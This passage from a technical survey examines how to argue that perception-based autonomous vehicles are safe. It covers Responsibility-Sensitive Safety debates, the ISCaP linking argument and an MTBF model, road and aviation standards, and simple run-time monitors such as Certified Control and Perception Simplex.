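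That reply is largely right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that someone standing in a residential street will at most accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate, moving 50 centimetres in total. The car has to be able to stop outside that radius. A child who runs into the road and keeps running breaks the assumption. Manheim answered that no driver can avoid every person who jumps out from behind an obstacle, and that safety in traffic means following rules that limit foreseeable dangers. He had claimed that such cars would only "have" accidents when their sensors are wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who act unpredictably and for events such as lightning strikes.

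Slippery roads are harder to exclude. If ice halves the braking of both cars in the earlier example, the safe gap grows from 43.2 to 75.9 metres, and a car that still keeps a gap of 43.2 metres will hit the one in front in the worst case. Manheim assigned this problem to traditional engineering analysis, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the parameters can change with the weather. But the car then has to detect the ice, so the braking parameter also depends on correct perception. Another commenter asked who would count as the cause of a crash on ice, given that the city could have salted the road.

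The commenter mainly argued that RSS proves something about an extremely simplified world, and that the whole difficulty is applying that proof to real roads. Even with accurate sensors, the software might misread the layout of the road, or roadworks might force cars out of their lanes. Manheim agreed that this step is difficult and crucial, but maintained that he had claimed only that a careful car would not be at fault.

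### Can safety in an open world be proved?

In another comment on Manheim's post, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich argued that the plan fails at the second layer, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved." Safety engineers know how to work with the failure rates of brakes and engines, but a controller can respond cautiously to perception errors only if the perception component outputs a measure of its uncertainty. Dietterich considers this problem solved for conditions like those in the training data. For new kinds of objects, the solution depends on the network representing them differently from familiar ones, which he believes nobody can guarantee. Prediction has the same problem, since dogs, kangaroos, toddlers and riders of newly invented vehicles all move differently.

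Manheim accepted this as a general claim but denied that it affects the narrower goal of building a car that doesn't cause accidents. He drew an analogy to software security, where a proof that a program has no buffer overflows is worth having even though it won't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

The comparison works for dangers that other people create, but not for errors in the car's own perception. If a car fails to recognize an unfamiliar vehicle in its lane and drives into it, the car has caused the crash, by Manheim's definition or anyone else's. Limiting the claim to crashes the car is to blame for removes reckless drivers from the sum above, but the sum still contains the sensing term, which includes errors on new objects.

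Dietterich's conclusion rules out only an unconditional proof. A proof that assumes perception detects every solid object above a certain size is still possible, and is useful if that assumption is nearly always true. Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and added the words to his title.

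Andrew Dickson makes a wider case against formal guarantees in the physical world. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics or biology, let alone human behaviour. Even with such rules, a proof about a real event would need accurate data on the initial conditions. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk.

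Dickson mainly criticizes proposals much bolder than RSS, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer can never make anything harmful. Driving is easier to model, and he expects verification to help make cars safer by checking their approximate models of the world. He would call the result an estimate rather than a guarantee. That description also fits Manheim's sum fairly well, because its largest terms have to be measured.

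He also asks how anyone can know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof. A car's brake pads wear down and a garage may refit its camera at a slightly different angle, but the b in the formula and the measured failure rates don't change, so someone has to keep inspecting the car. Dietterich made a similar point about the companies that run such systems when he recommended the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. He thinks budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to safety.

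## A template linking perception tests to vehicle safety

Manheim's sum requires the chance per hour that a sensing fault causes a crash, but developers usually have only test scores for the perception component. The part of a safety case that connects the two is called the linking argument, and many safety cases lack one. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an earlier template for autonomous vehicles. The template's sample claims include that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

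Salay and Czarnecki, who also developed PURSS, wrote the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) with colleagues to fill this gap. ISCaP is a generic argument that developers complete for their own vehicle. It deals with sequences of perception errors, because developers can learn little about them from average accuracy.

### Five misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames (a frame is one image or scan), and five misses in a row are dangerous. If frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian in all five frames of a given run is

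0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003.

If each miss makes a miss in the next frame 80 per cent likely, the chance is

0.05 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.02,

which is about 65,000 times higher. Yet both detectors score 95 per cent on a test that counts frames. A third detector might miss the pedestrian in only 1 per cent of frames, but with the same tendency to repeat its mistakes. It has a fifth of the first detector's error rate and is about 13,000 times more likely to miss five frames in a row.

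Repeated misses are to be expected, for the same reason that low sun could spoil ten taxiing images in a row.

### Three levels of argument

In the safety case, ISCaP sits between the argument that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, above it, and the argument that presents the perception component's test results, below it. Every step within ISCaP is deductive, so if the lower claims are true, the upper ones must be too. Only the claims at the bottom are generalizations from test results. Nearly all the claims are upper limits on probabilities, so an engineer can calculate the top one from the rest.

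The top claim limits the probability that a perception error causes a crash, assuming that everything else in the vehicle works as designed. Nobody can test this directly, so Salay and colleagues break it down into hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern has two parts:

- a driving situation in which a certain behaviour by the vehicle would lead to a crash, such as waiting to turn left while another car approaches;
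- the sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour, such as missing the approaching car, or misjudging its speed, over several frames.

The chance of a crash through one pattern is the product of three terms:

exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate is how often one of the listed error sequences occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often a crash results when the situation and such a sequence occur together. A separate claim is that no other error sequence can cause a crash in that situation.

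The top claim comes from adding up the patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. To set the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. They note that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated ones. The assumption is doubtful because a network can fail in situations that people find easy.

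The misperception rate breaks down further by conditions that affect perception but not the vehicle's motion, such as rain or an unusual paint colour. For each condition, a formula connects the probability of a dangerous sequence to the single-frame error rate. Engineers measure this error rate on frames from the relevant situation and condition, counting only errors that belong to the pattern.

The developer can start with a limit on the top claim and divide it among the patterns as a risk budget, or start with test results at the bottom and use them to estimate the risk at the top. Retraining the network changes only the measured error rates in the argument.

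### A stopped car ahead

The case study concerns PointPillars, a network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in LiDAR scans. It processes ten frames a second on a vehicle with a top speed of 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s. The vehicle approaches a stopped car and brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop 4 metres behind it. In an emergency it can brake at 2.86 m/s². If the software stops detecting the stationary car, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s².

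Salay and colleagues calculated that the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable is 0.48 seconds. According to the equations of motion, the worst moment for an interruption is about 15 metres from the stopped car, when the vehicle has slowed to 6.7 m/s. The paper gives 19.65 metres, which matches the distance covered since braking began. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, the vehicle is travelling at 8.1 m/s with 11.5 metres left, exactly the distance emergency braking needs.

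That interruption takes five frames. The vehicle also has a tracker, a program that keeps a record of each detected object from frame to frame and drops it only after nine consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 9 + 5 = 14 frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the pattern covers every approach with 14 or more misses, in any order.

To measure the miss rate, the researchers used frames with a car ahead from KITTI, a set of recordings made in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as a separate condition:

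| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames with the car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting the last row by the share of scenes gives a misperception rate of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the vehicle approaches a stopped car once every 500 metres. These assumptions give a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

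This small probability is per frame, and an hour of driving has 36,000 frames. At 40 km/h the vehicle makes 80 such approaches an hour, so the limit amounts to one crash in about 125 hours. That rate is an upper limit from a demonstration and doesn't predict how often the vehicle would crash, but the evidence still falls far short of what a real safety case would need.

Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the calculated risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. The upper limit on their miss rate is high because it is based on only 67 frames, three of which contain a miss. The paper's approximation works poorly with so few misses, and an exact calculation raises the limit to about 15 per cent. This increases the chance of 14 misses from 0.2 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Collecting more frames of crowded scenes would probably lower the calculated risk with less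 effort than retraining the network.

### When misses persist

The formula for 14 misses in 55 frames assumes that frames are independent, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. If frames were independent, a detector could miss the car in 3.8 per cent of frames in every condition and still meet a very demanding limit of about one crash of this kind in a million hours.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it counts 14 scattered misses as dangerous although the tracker would bridge them. But persistent misses can easily outweigh this caution. Suppose the detector misses the car in 5.2 per cent of frames, and 80 per cent of misses are followed by another in the next frame. The chance of missing the car in every frame of a given run of 14 is then 0.3 per cent, nearly 30 times the case study's limit for the entire approach. In the extreme case, all the misses come from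 cars that the detector never sees, and about one approach in 19 is dangerous. The frame-by-frame test gives a miss rate of 5.2 per cent in all these cases.

Salay and colleagues consider independence reasonable for typical cars, but they expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 is persistently missed, those cars alone raise the misperception rate to ten times the case study's limit. ISCaP can account for such cars because each condition can have its own formula, but a developer has to find out how common they are. That requires recordings of many different cars, not more frames of the same ones. If the detector persistently missed none of 3,000 randomly chosen cars, the developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such cars make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

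The case study also covers only missed detections, and assumes that once the software detects the car, it gets everything else about the car right. A failure like the changing labels in the Tempe crash would need a separate pattern.

### From perception errors to hours between failures

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) propose a simpler link in *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF stands for mean time between failures). They multiply the rate of dangerous perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision. The inverse of the product is the average time between collisions.

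The worked example is a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead on a German motorway. The traffic situations come from 150 hours of drone recordings. A situation counts as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car behind could reach it within five seconds. Situations were dangerous 31 per cent of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, 18 per cent at 100 to 130 km/h and 12 per cent above that. The average, weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, is 19.9 per cent, so about one dangerous miss in five leads to a collision. (The paper prints 0.176 for this average in one place, but its results use 0.199.) To have at most one collision in a million hours, the car can therefore have at most five dangerous misses in that time.

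Oboril and colleagues then reversed the calculation, again using PointPillars. In 1.4 hours of recordings from the company Lyft, they found three dangerous misses lasting 17 frames in total, or 12.1 missed frames per hour (the paper says per second). At that rate, the model gives a severe collision every 25 minutes. Human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair to automated cars, because a real one would combine several sensors. They also assumed the worst case when judging the misses, with the vehicle ahead standing still and the car travelling at the speed limit.

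The result also depends on what counts as one error. Oboril and colleagues treat each missed frame as a new event. If the three misses count as three events, the time between collisions rises from 25 minutes to 2.3 hours. ISCaP's patterns distinguish a miss of one frame from a miss of 15, but neither of these counts does. Oboril and colleagues plan to add the duration of errors in later work.

The multiplication is valid only if perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. Heavy rain breaks this condition because it makes vehicles harder to detect and also makes drivers brake.

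### How a new planner changes the evidence

Oboril and colleagues count an error only if it changes the planner's safety decision. For a planner that follows RSS, an error counts when the perceived distance to the car ahead is larger than the safe gap but the true distance is smaller. Like the PURSS test and the criterion by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, this metric weighs errors by their effect on planning, so the score is specific to one planner.

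The two sets of RSS parameters in the last section show how much this matters. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, one set requires a gap of 43.2 metres and the other 34.1 metres. Here is how two errors count under each:

| True distance | Perceived distance | Planner with a 43.2-metre gap | Planner with a 34.1-metre gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 45 m | Dangerous: fails to brake | Harmless: no need to brake |
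| 33 m | 36 m | Harmless: brakes anyway | Dangerous: fails to brake |

A perception component that makes only the second error would score perfectly with the first planner. If the developer then switched to shorter gaps, the same component would make the car follow too closely.

ISCaP has the same weakness. The number 14 in the case study comes from the braking rates, the driving policy and the tracker. If a new planner stopped 2 metres behind the other car instead of 4, an interruption of 0.34 seconds would be enough for a crash. Thirteen misses would then be dangerous, and the calculated risk would triple with the same detector and the same test frames. A tracker that dropped objects after four misses instead of nine would raise the risk about 160 times. (A longer memory has its own dangers, as the Cruise car that hit a bus showed.)

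In the motorway model, the planner also affects the share of time spent in dangerous situations. The 19.9 per cent figure comes from human drivers, and Oboril and colleagues note that an automated vehicle may behave entirely differently.

Developers don't necessarily have to repeat the tests. If they stored the detector's output for every frame along with the true positions, they can rescore the old recordings under the new planner, but only if the recordings include the situations the new planner puts the vehicle in. Perception contracts handle such changes better because the limit on the error stays fixed, and the developer has to prove that the new planner is safe within it. The old perception evidence still applies as long as the vehicle stays within the states and conditions that the evidence covers.

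*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) proposes a "live" safety case, in which software automatically identifies the claims that a change affects. Each claim has an indicator that can show it to be false. Some indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, give early warning, while others, such as crashes, measure harm directly. If an indicator shows that a claim has failed in service, the developer may have to take the fleet off the road while engineers find the cause.

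### What the road standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of cars, covers hazards from faulty electronics. It requires a safety case compiled from the documents produced during development. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* explains that the standard suits perception poorly because it implicitly assumes that developers can specify everything a component should do, which nobody can for perception. The current edition dates from 2018. Its replacement is still a draft, and ISO (2026) lists one part as reaching the voting stage on 14 October 2026.

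ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The preliminary 2019 version required developers to identify the events that can trigger hazardous behaviour, but did not specify how to carry out the perception tests. A hazardous misperception pattern could precisely describe one known scenario.

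ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is a publicly available specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue this type of document before there is enough agreement for a full standard. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance on developing a structured safety argument throughout the system's life.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the latest edition, which added trucks. The standard centres on the safety case and emphasizes that developers must analyse how system changes affect that case. In the early version covered by the review of perception testing, developers had to give the rates of missed objects and false alarms as evidence that perception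 works acceptably, while other metrics were optional. The first two detectors in the pedestrian example could have met this requirement with the same rate of missed objects, although one is 65,000 times more likely to miss a pedestrian in five consecutive frames.

UL 4600 has criteria for judging a safety case but no process or requirements for constructing one, as Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, point out. They derived ten requirements for the structure from the literature and their own experience. The resulting safety case contains these main parts:

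- a product argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk;
- a process argument that the organisation is capable of developing such a vehicle, and follows the relevant laws and standards;
- a context argument that explains the system, its operating conditions and the terms used to outside assessors;
- a soundness argument about the methods used to deal with uncertainty in the safety case itself.

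This structure applies to the whole vehicle and has no step linking perception errors to crashes. ISCaP could supply that step within the product argument. The soundness argument would then need to support ISCaP's assumption that frames are independent, and an assessor could challenge the assumption there.

Loba and colleagues (2026) add that developers should develop the safety argument alongside the vehicle from the earliest stages. They warn that gathering evidence first leads to an argument built around whatever evidence is available. For perception, that evidence is likely to be average accuracy on a test set.

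### Aviation rules still in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

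Systems that operate with little or no human involvement, such as an aircraft that lands without a pilot, are at an earlier stage. EASA covers them in a draft concept paper released in June 2026 for ten weeks of comment.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, named ARP6983 and ED-324. A draft was open for comment in August and September 2025. A presentation from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and guidance on use cases are due in June 2027.

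In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests questions to ask companies seeking approval for such systems. One is how their evidence is "linked to the safety assessment", but the paper doesn't describe a method for making that link.

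## Checking perception at run time with a simpler program

The linking arguments in the last section depend on how often the perception network makes dangerous errors, which is hard to establish. Some researchers instead verify a simpler safety monitor that can override the main system. This approach needs no bound on the network's error, whereas the preimage methods for lane following and the conformal shield for the taxiing robot do.

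A system's trusted base is the set of parts that a safety property depends on. In encrypted messaging, for example, the programs that encrypt and decrypt have to be correct, but the equipment that carries the message can be faulty or even hostile without exposing the message's contents. To make the same argument for a car, a developer has to show that the trusted base is enough to keep the car safe and that nothing outside the base can interfere with it.

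Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, explain why this is difficult when the monitor has to perceive the road for itself. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions). These aims conflict in falling snow. A simple monitor might brake whenever 10 per cent of LiDAR points are too close. Heavy snow could then stop the car on an empty road, and the monitor would miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10 per cent of the beams. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles needs a complicated algorithm, which is hard to verify.

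### Certificates for a clear lane

Certified Control leaves perception to the main system, which must send the monitor a certificate to show that each action is safe. The certificate contains the proposed action, some sensor data and, if needed, an interpretation of the data, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to submit but can't alter or invent any. The design relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

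In the main example, the car wants to continue straight ahead. The main system filters out reflections from snow and submits the remaining LiDAR points in rows. The monitor then checks three properties:

- Distance: every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach across the lane from edge to edge and from top to bottom.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points, and between rows, stay within set limits.

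Each point is evidence that nothing solid blocked the beam before that point. For instance, if the points in a row are at most 20 centimetres apart, an object wider than that would have blocked at least one beam in every row it crossed. If the main system mistakes a real obstacle for snow and leaves out its points, the certificate has a gap and fails the density check.

The monitor has 32 lines of code. The software that builds the certificate has 2,162, most of them in general-purpose libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines perform the checks correctly. They also proved that any row of points passing the checks has no gap wider than the limit, and confirmed this with an automated prover for rows of 3 to 99 points. The LiDAR, the brakes and the low-level control software remain in the trusted base without a proof, as does the signing of LiDAR points, which the researchers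 timed but did not build into the car.

The argument from these checks to a clear road has some gaps, one of which is an easily corrected error in the stated theorem. Suppose rows may be up to 30 centimetres apart and points may lie up to 5 centimetres above or below the height of their row. The theorem rules out obstacles taller than 35 centimetres, but an obstacle of nearly 40 centimetres can fit between two rows if the lower row's points are 5 centimetres low and the upper row's are 5 centimetres high.

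The beams fan out from a single scanner, so the certificate covers only a pyramid-shaped part of the lane. If the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the stopping distance is 40 metres, the pyramid is only about 0.9 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. An earlier check would have detected a stationary obstacle outside the pyramid, but a pedestrian who has just stepped in from the side could be missed. The certificate also needs something beyond the stopping distance to reflect the beams. Walls do this indoors, but on an open road some beams may never return, which would leave gaps in the certificate even when the lane is empty.

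### Confetti, cables and lane lines

Jackson and colleagues tested the LiDAR certificate on a one-tenth-scale race car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then changed the main system so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the idea can work, but the paper reports no rates of missed obstacles or needless stops. The car also ran a slightly earlier version of the monitor than the one they verified.

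They also designed a certificate for lane lines found in a camera image. The monitor checks that the two lines are parallel and a plausible distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to confirm that the image has markings where the lines should be. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or when queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a production car. This monitor has also not been proved correct.

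Camera evidence is weaker than LiDAR evidence because a pixel doesn't show that any part of the road is clear. A streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier can pass for a lane line. To catch this, a third certificate adds LiDAR points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate. However, the main system also supplies the ground's position to the monitor without evidence, so the algorithm that finds the ground becomes part of the trusted base.

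### An obstacle detector with a known limit

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, give the monitor its own perception but limit it to detecting obstacles. Their safety layer uses Depth Clustering, an existing LiDAR algorithm that involves no learning. The safety layer compares the obstacles it finds with those the network reports, and brakes if the network has missed one that the car could hit before it can stop.

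The algorithm works upwards through each vertical column of LiDAR points and computes the slope from one point to the next. On flat ground the slope is close to zero. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the start of an obstacle. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope between those points is 90 degrees, so the algorithm always detects it. If only one beam hits, detection depends on how far the last ground point is from the obstacle. For a hit 30 centimetres up, that point must be less than 1.7 metres in front of the obstacle, or the slope will be under 10 degrees.

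The guarantee holds under three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range returns a signal. Fog, smoke and rain can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the LiDAR on Waymo's cars.
- At least one beam in the column hits the ground before the obstacle. On the same cars, this rules out anything closer than 6.7 metres unless extra sensors cover that area.

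The distance at which detection is certain then gives a speed limit. If the car can brake at a, the monitor takes L seconds to respond, and D is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for their simulated car, assuming braking of 7.5 m/s² and a response time of 0.01 seconds. The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but this limit implies that it is certain to detect the back of a car only within about 21 metres, because its 32 beams are far apart. The assumed response time is too short, since they measured times of up to 0.048 seconds for the safety layer, but using that figure lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s.

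The same formula shows how much the guarantee depends on the sensor and the air. The table keeps their braking and response time, and uses their rule of thumb that haze cuts LiDAR range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100:

| LiDAR and conditions | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 32 beams, clear air | 21 m | 17.7 m/s |
| Simulated, 32 beams, haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s |
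| Simulated, 32 beams, dense fog | None: no beam reaches the ground | – |
| Waymo's, 64 beams, clear air | 75 m | 33 m/s |

### Results on recordings and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. After they removed obstacles that were too close or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 were left. An automatic comparison counted 163 of these as missed. The researchers inspected all 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data set and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. This strongly supports the geometry, although the researchers were judging their own detector, and the same vehicles appear in many scans, so there were far fewer than 7,565 different objects.

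They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the network's output. Below the speed limit, these runs had the same results as runs in which the car braked from the start. Above it, there were more collisions than with immediate braking.

The theorem covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it doesn't cover planner errors after the network has detected an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one motivation for their work, but their monitor might not have braked for Elaine Herzberg. It overrides the main system only when an object is missing from that system's output, and Uber's software had detected her. A LiDAR certificate doesn't depend on labels, so it would have failed once she was in the car's lane and within stopping distance.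 That was about 1.5 seconds before impact, when braking could have made the crash less severe but might not have prevented it.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) describes a similar LiDAR detector for an air taxi. The detector must distinguish the landing pad from an object lying on it, so it compares the measured distance with the expected distance to the pad. The safety argument therefore also depends on the positions of the pad and the aircraft being correct.

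### Needless braking

A monitor that can't tell one lane from another may brake for a car parked beside the road. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this in the CARLA simulator by placing a stationary obstacle in a neighbouring lane and making the driving network miss it. The car finished all ten runs with the network alone, since the obstacle was not in its way. With Perception Simplex, it finished only one, because the monitor braked it to a stop in the other nine.

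They then let the monitor use the lane lines detected by the network. When an obstacle was in the next lane, the car now only released the accelerator. It finished seven of ten runs and took about 15 seconds per run, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

Safety engineers normally keep learned outputs out of a monitor. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the borrowed output is correct and neither depends on the network's obstacle detection nor feeds into it. They argue that the car needs correct lane lines anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But if the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong, the new monitor may not brake for an obstacle that the old one would have braked for. The proof treats the two outputs as independent even when one model produces both from the same sensor data, as in these tests. Glare could therefore make both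 wrong, and the same problem makes it unreliable to multiply the failure rates of redundant sensors.

Another remedy is to tell the planner about the missed obstacle before braking becomes necessary. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's lane, the planner found a safe way past it in 29 of 39 runs.

### Reading signals

LiDAR geometry doesn't help a car respond to a red light, because the correct response depends on what the object means. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, which is that their monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

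In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) tested certificates on three German railway signals, one meaning "stop" and two that allow the train to pass. All three contain two half-circles, but at different angles. A network finds and classifies the signal, and the monitor checks that the image contains two similar shapes at the correct angle for that signal. On 28,283 generated images, the monitor cut one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3. It also rejected many correct detections, so the share of signals found fell from 61 to 52 per cent.

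Whether a certificate checker makes a train safer depends on how the train responds when the checker rejects a detection. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, simulated a train in a shunting yard. Its safety shield had a record of the signals' locations and stopped the train if no signal was detected at one of them. Without the checker, 82.8 per cent of 500 runs were safe. With the checker, 63.0 per cent were safe, even though it rejected every false detection.

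The cause was a signal that first allowed the train to pass and then changed back to "stop". The shield no longer intervened after the first reading, so when the checker rejected the correct "stop", the train carried on. The train simulation treated a rejected "stop" as no signal at all, whereas a rejected certificate on the race car means that the car must not proceed. A safer rule would require fresh, confirmed permission to pass throughout the approach, but the checker rejects so many correct readings that the train would often stand still.

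### Does a provable gate prove too little?

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls such monitors guards and describes a dilemma in designing them. A guard without machine learning can be verified, but its interventions are crude and perhaps unacceptable. To interpret the scene well enough to intervene sensibly, a guard needs learned perception, and then it can't be verified either. A verifiable guard would then either block normal driving or have a proof that covers too little to matter.

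The results support much of this objection. Perception Simplex stopped the car needlessly in nine of ten runs, and the version that did better relies on learned lane lines. Neither architecture has a theorem covering a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. *Planning to Stop* (2026), which builds on the same separation of proposing and checking for robots, makes the related point that an emergency brake can guarantee a safe abort but is not enough to reach the destination.

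But part of this trade-off depends on hardware. A LiDAR with more beams raises the speed limit in the table from city to motorway speeds. Perception Simplex also brakes needlessly mainly when the network misses something harmless, so a better network makes this rarer without weakening the proof. Even a narrow guarantee can prevent deaths. Bansal and colleagues found public investigation reports for four fatal crashes, and in three of them the software had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier.

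Certified Control comes closest to escaping the dilemma because the unverified system does the difficult filtering, which keeps the gate simple. The confetti tests are too few to show how often the gate would stop a real car on a snowy road. The approach also works only where compact evidence of safety exists. Points beyond the stopping distance are evidence that a lane is clear, but no set of sensor readings proves that a child on the pavement will stay there.

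### Guards that are themselves learned

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards by where they get their information about the world. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a fully verified guard, because ordinary navigation equipment supplies the drone's position. A guard for a self-driving car often takes its list of nearby objects from the same learned perception as the planner. A check based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, gives no protection against hitting a pedestrian who is missing from that list.

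Giving the guard a second, differently trained network helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can show the two networks fail independently. They recommend layers like those of a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects deviations, and a verified shutdown system is the last resort. In a car, learned guards would handle most problems smoothly, and a simple verified emergency brake would rarely have to act. For example, if the planner treats an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, a learned guard could change lanes before the brake reacts to an unknown obstruction.

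This design makes crude interventions rarer, but the strong guarantee still comes from the verified brake and covers only the hazards that the brake can detect. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one of many kinds of accident, and that robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews without hitting anything.

Learned monitors can also look for signs that the network is unreliable on its current input. The run-time guard on TaxiNet did this but missed most of the wrong position estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a system that keeps predicting what its sensors should receive next and treats a large prediction error as a surprise. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, the system could infer that something undetected, such as a white truck against a bright sky, is hiding it, and slow down or change lanes. They report no tests of this design.

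Such monitors need a very low error rate. One that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary images would raise 18 false alarms a minute at 30 images per second. Waiting for several flagged images in a row would reduce the false alarms but delay the response. The rate of missed warnings is even harder to estimate, because developers can measure it only on unfamiliar objects they have thought to include. A geometric detector doesn't have this problem with solid obstacles, because a kangaroo reflects a laser beam much as a parked car does, whether or not either was in the training data.

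## End-to-end steering and driving by one network

Perception contracts, linking arguments and many safety monitors rely on a state estimate that perception passes to the planner. In end-to-end driving, one trained model maps sensor data to a path or control commands. The two steps ŝ = h(o) and u = π(ŝ) become a single function u = N(o), and nothing inside N has to correspond to a state variable such as the distance to the car ahead.

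Using a single network removes the boundary between perception and planning, where assume-guarantee reasoning divided the safety argument. In the stop-sign example, the network wouldn't output a position for the sign that engineers could check against the true one. Developers also can't count missed detections, as in the ISCaP safety case, or retrain perception while keeping a proof about planning.

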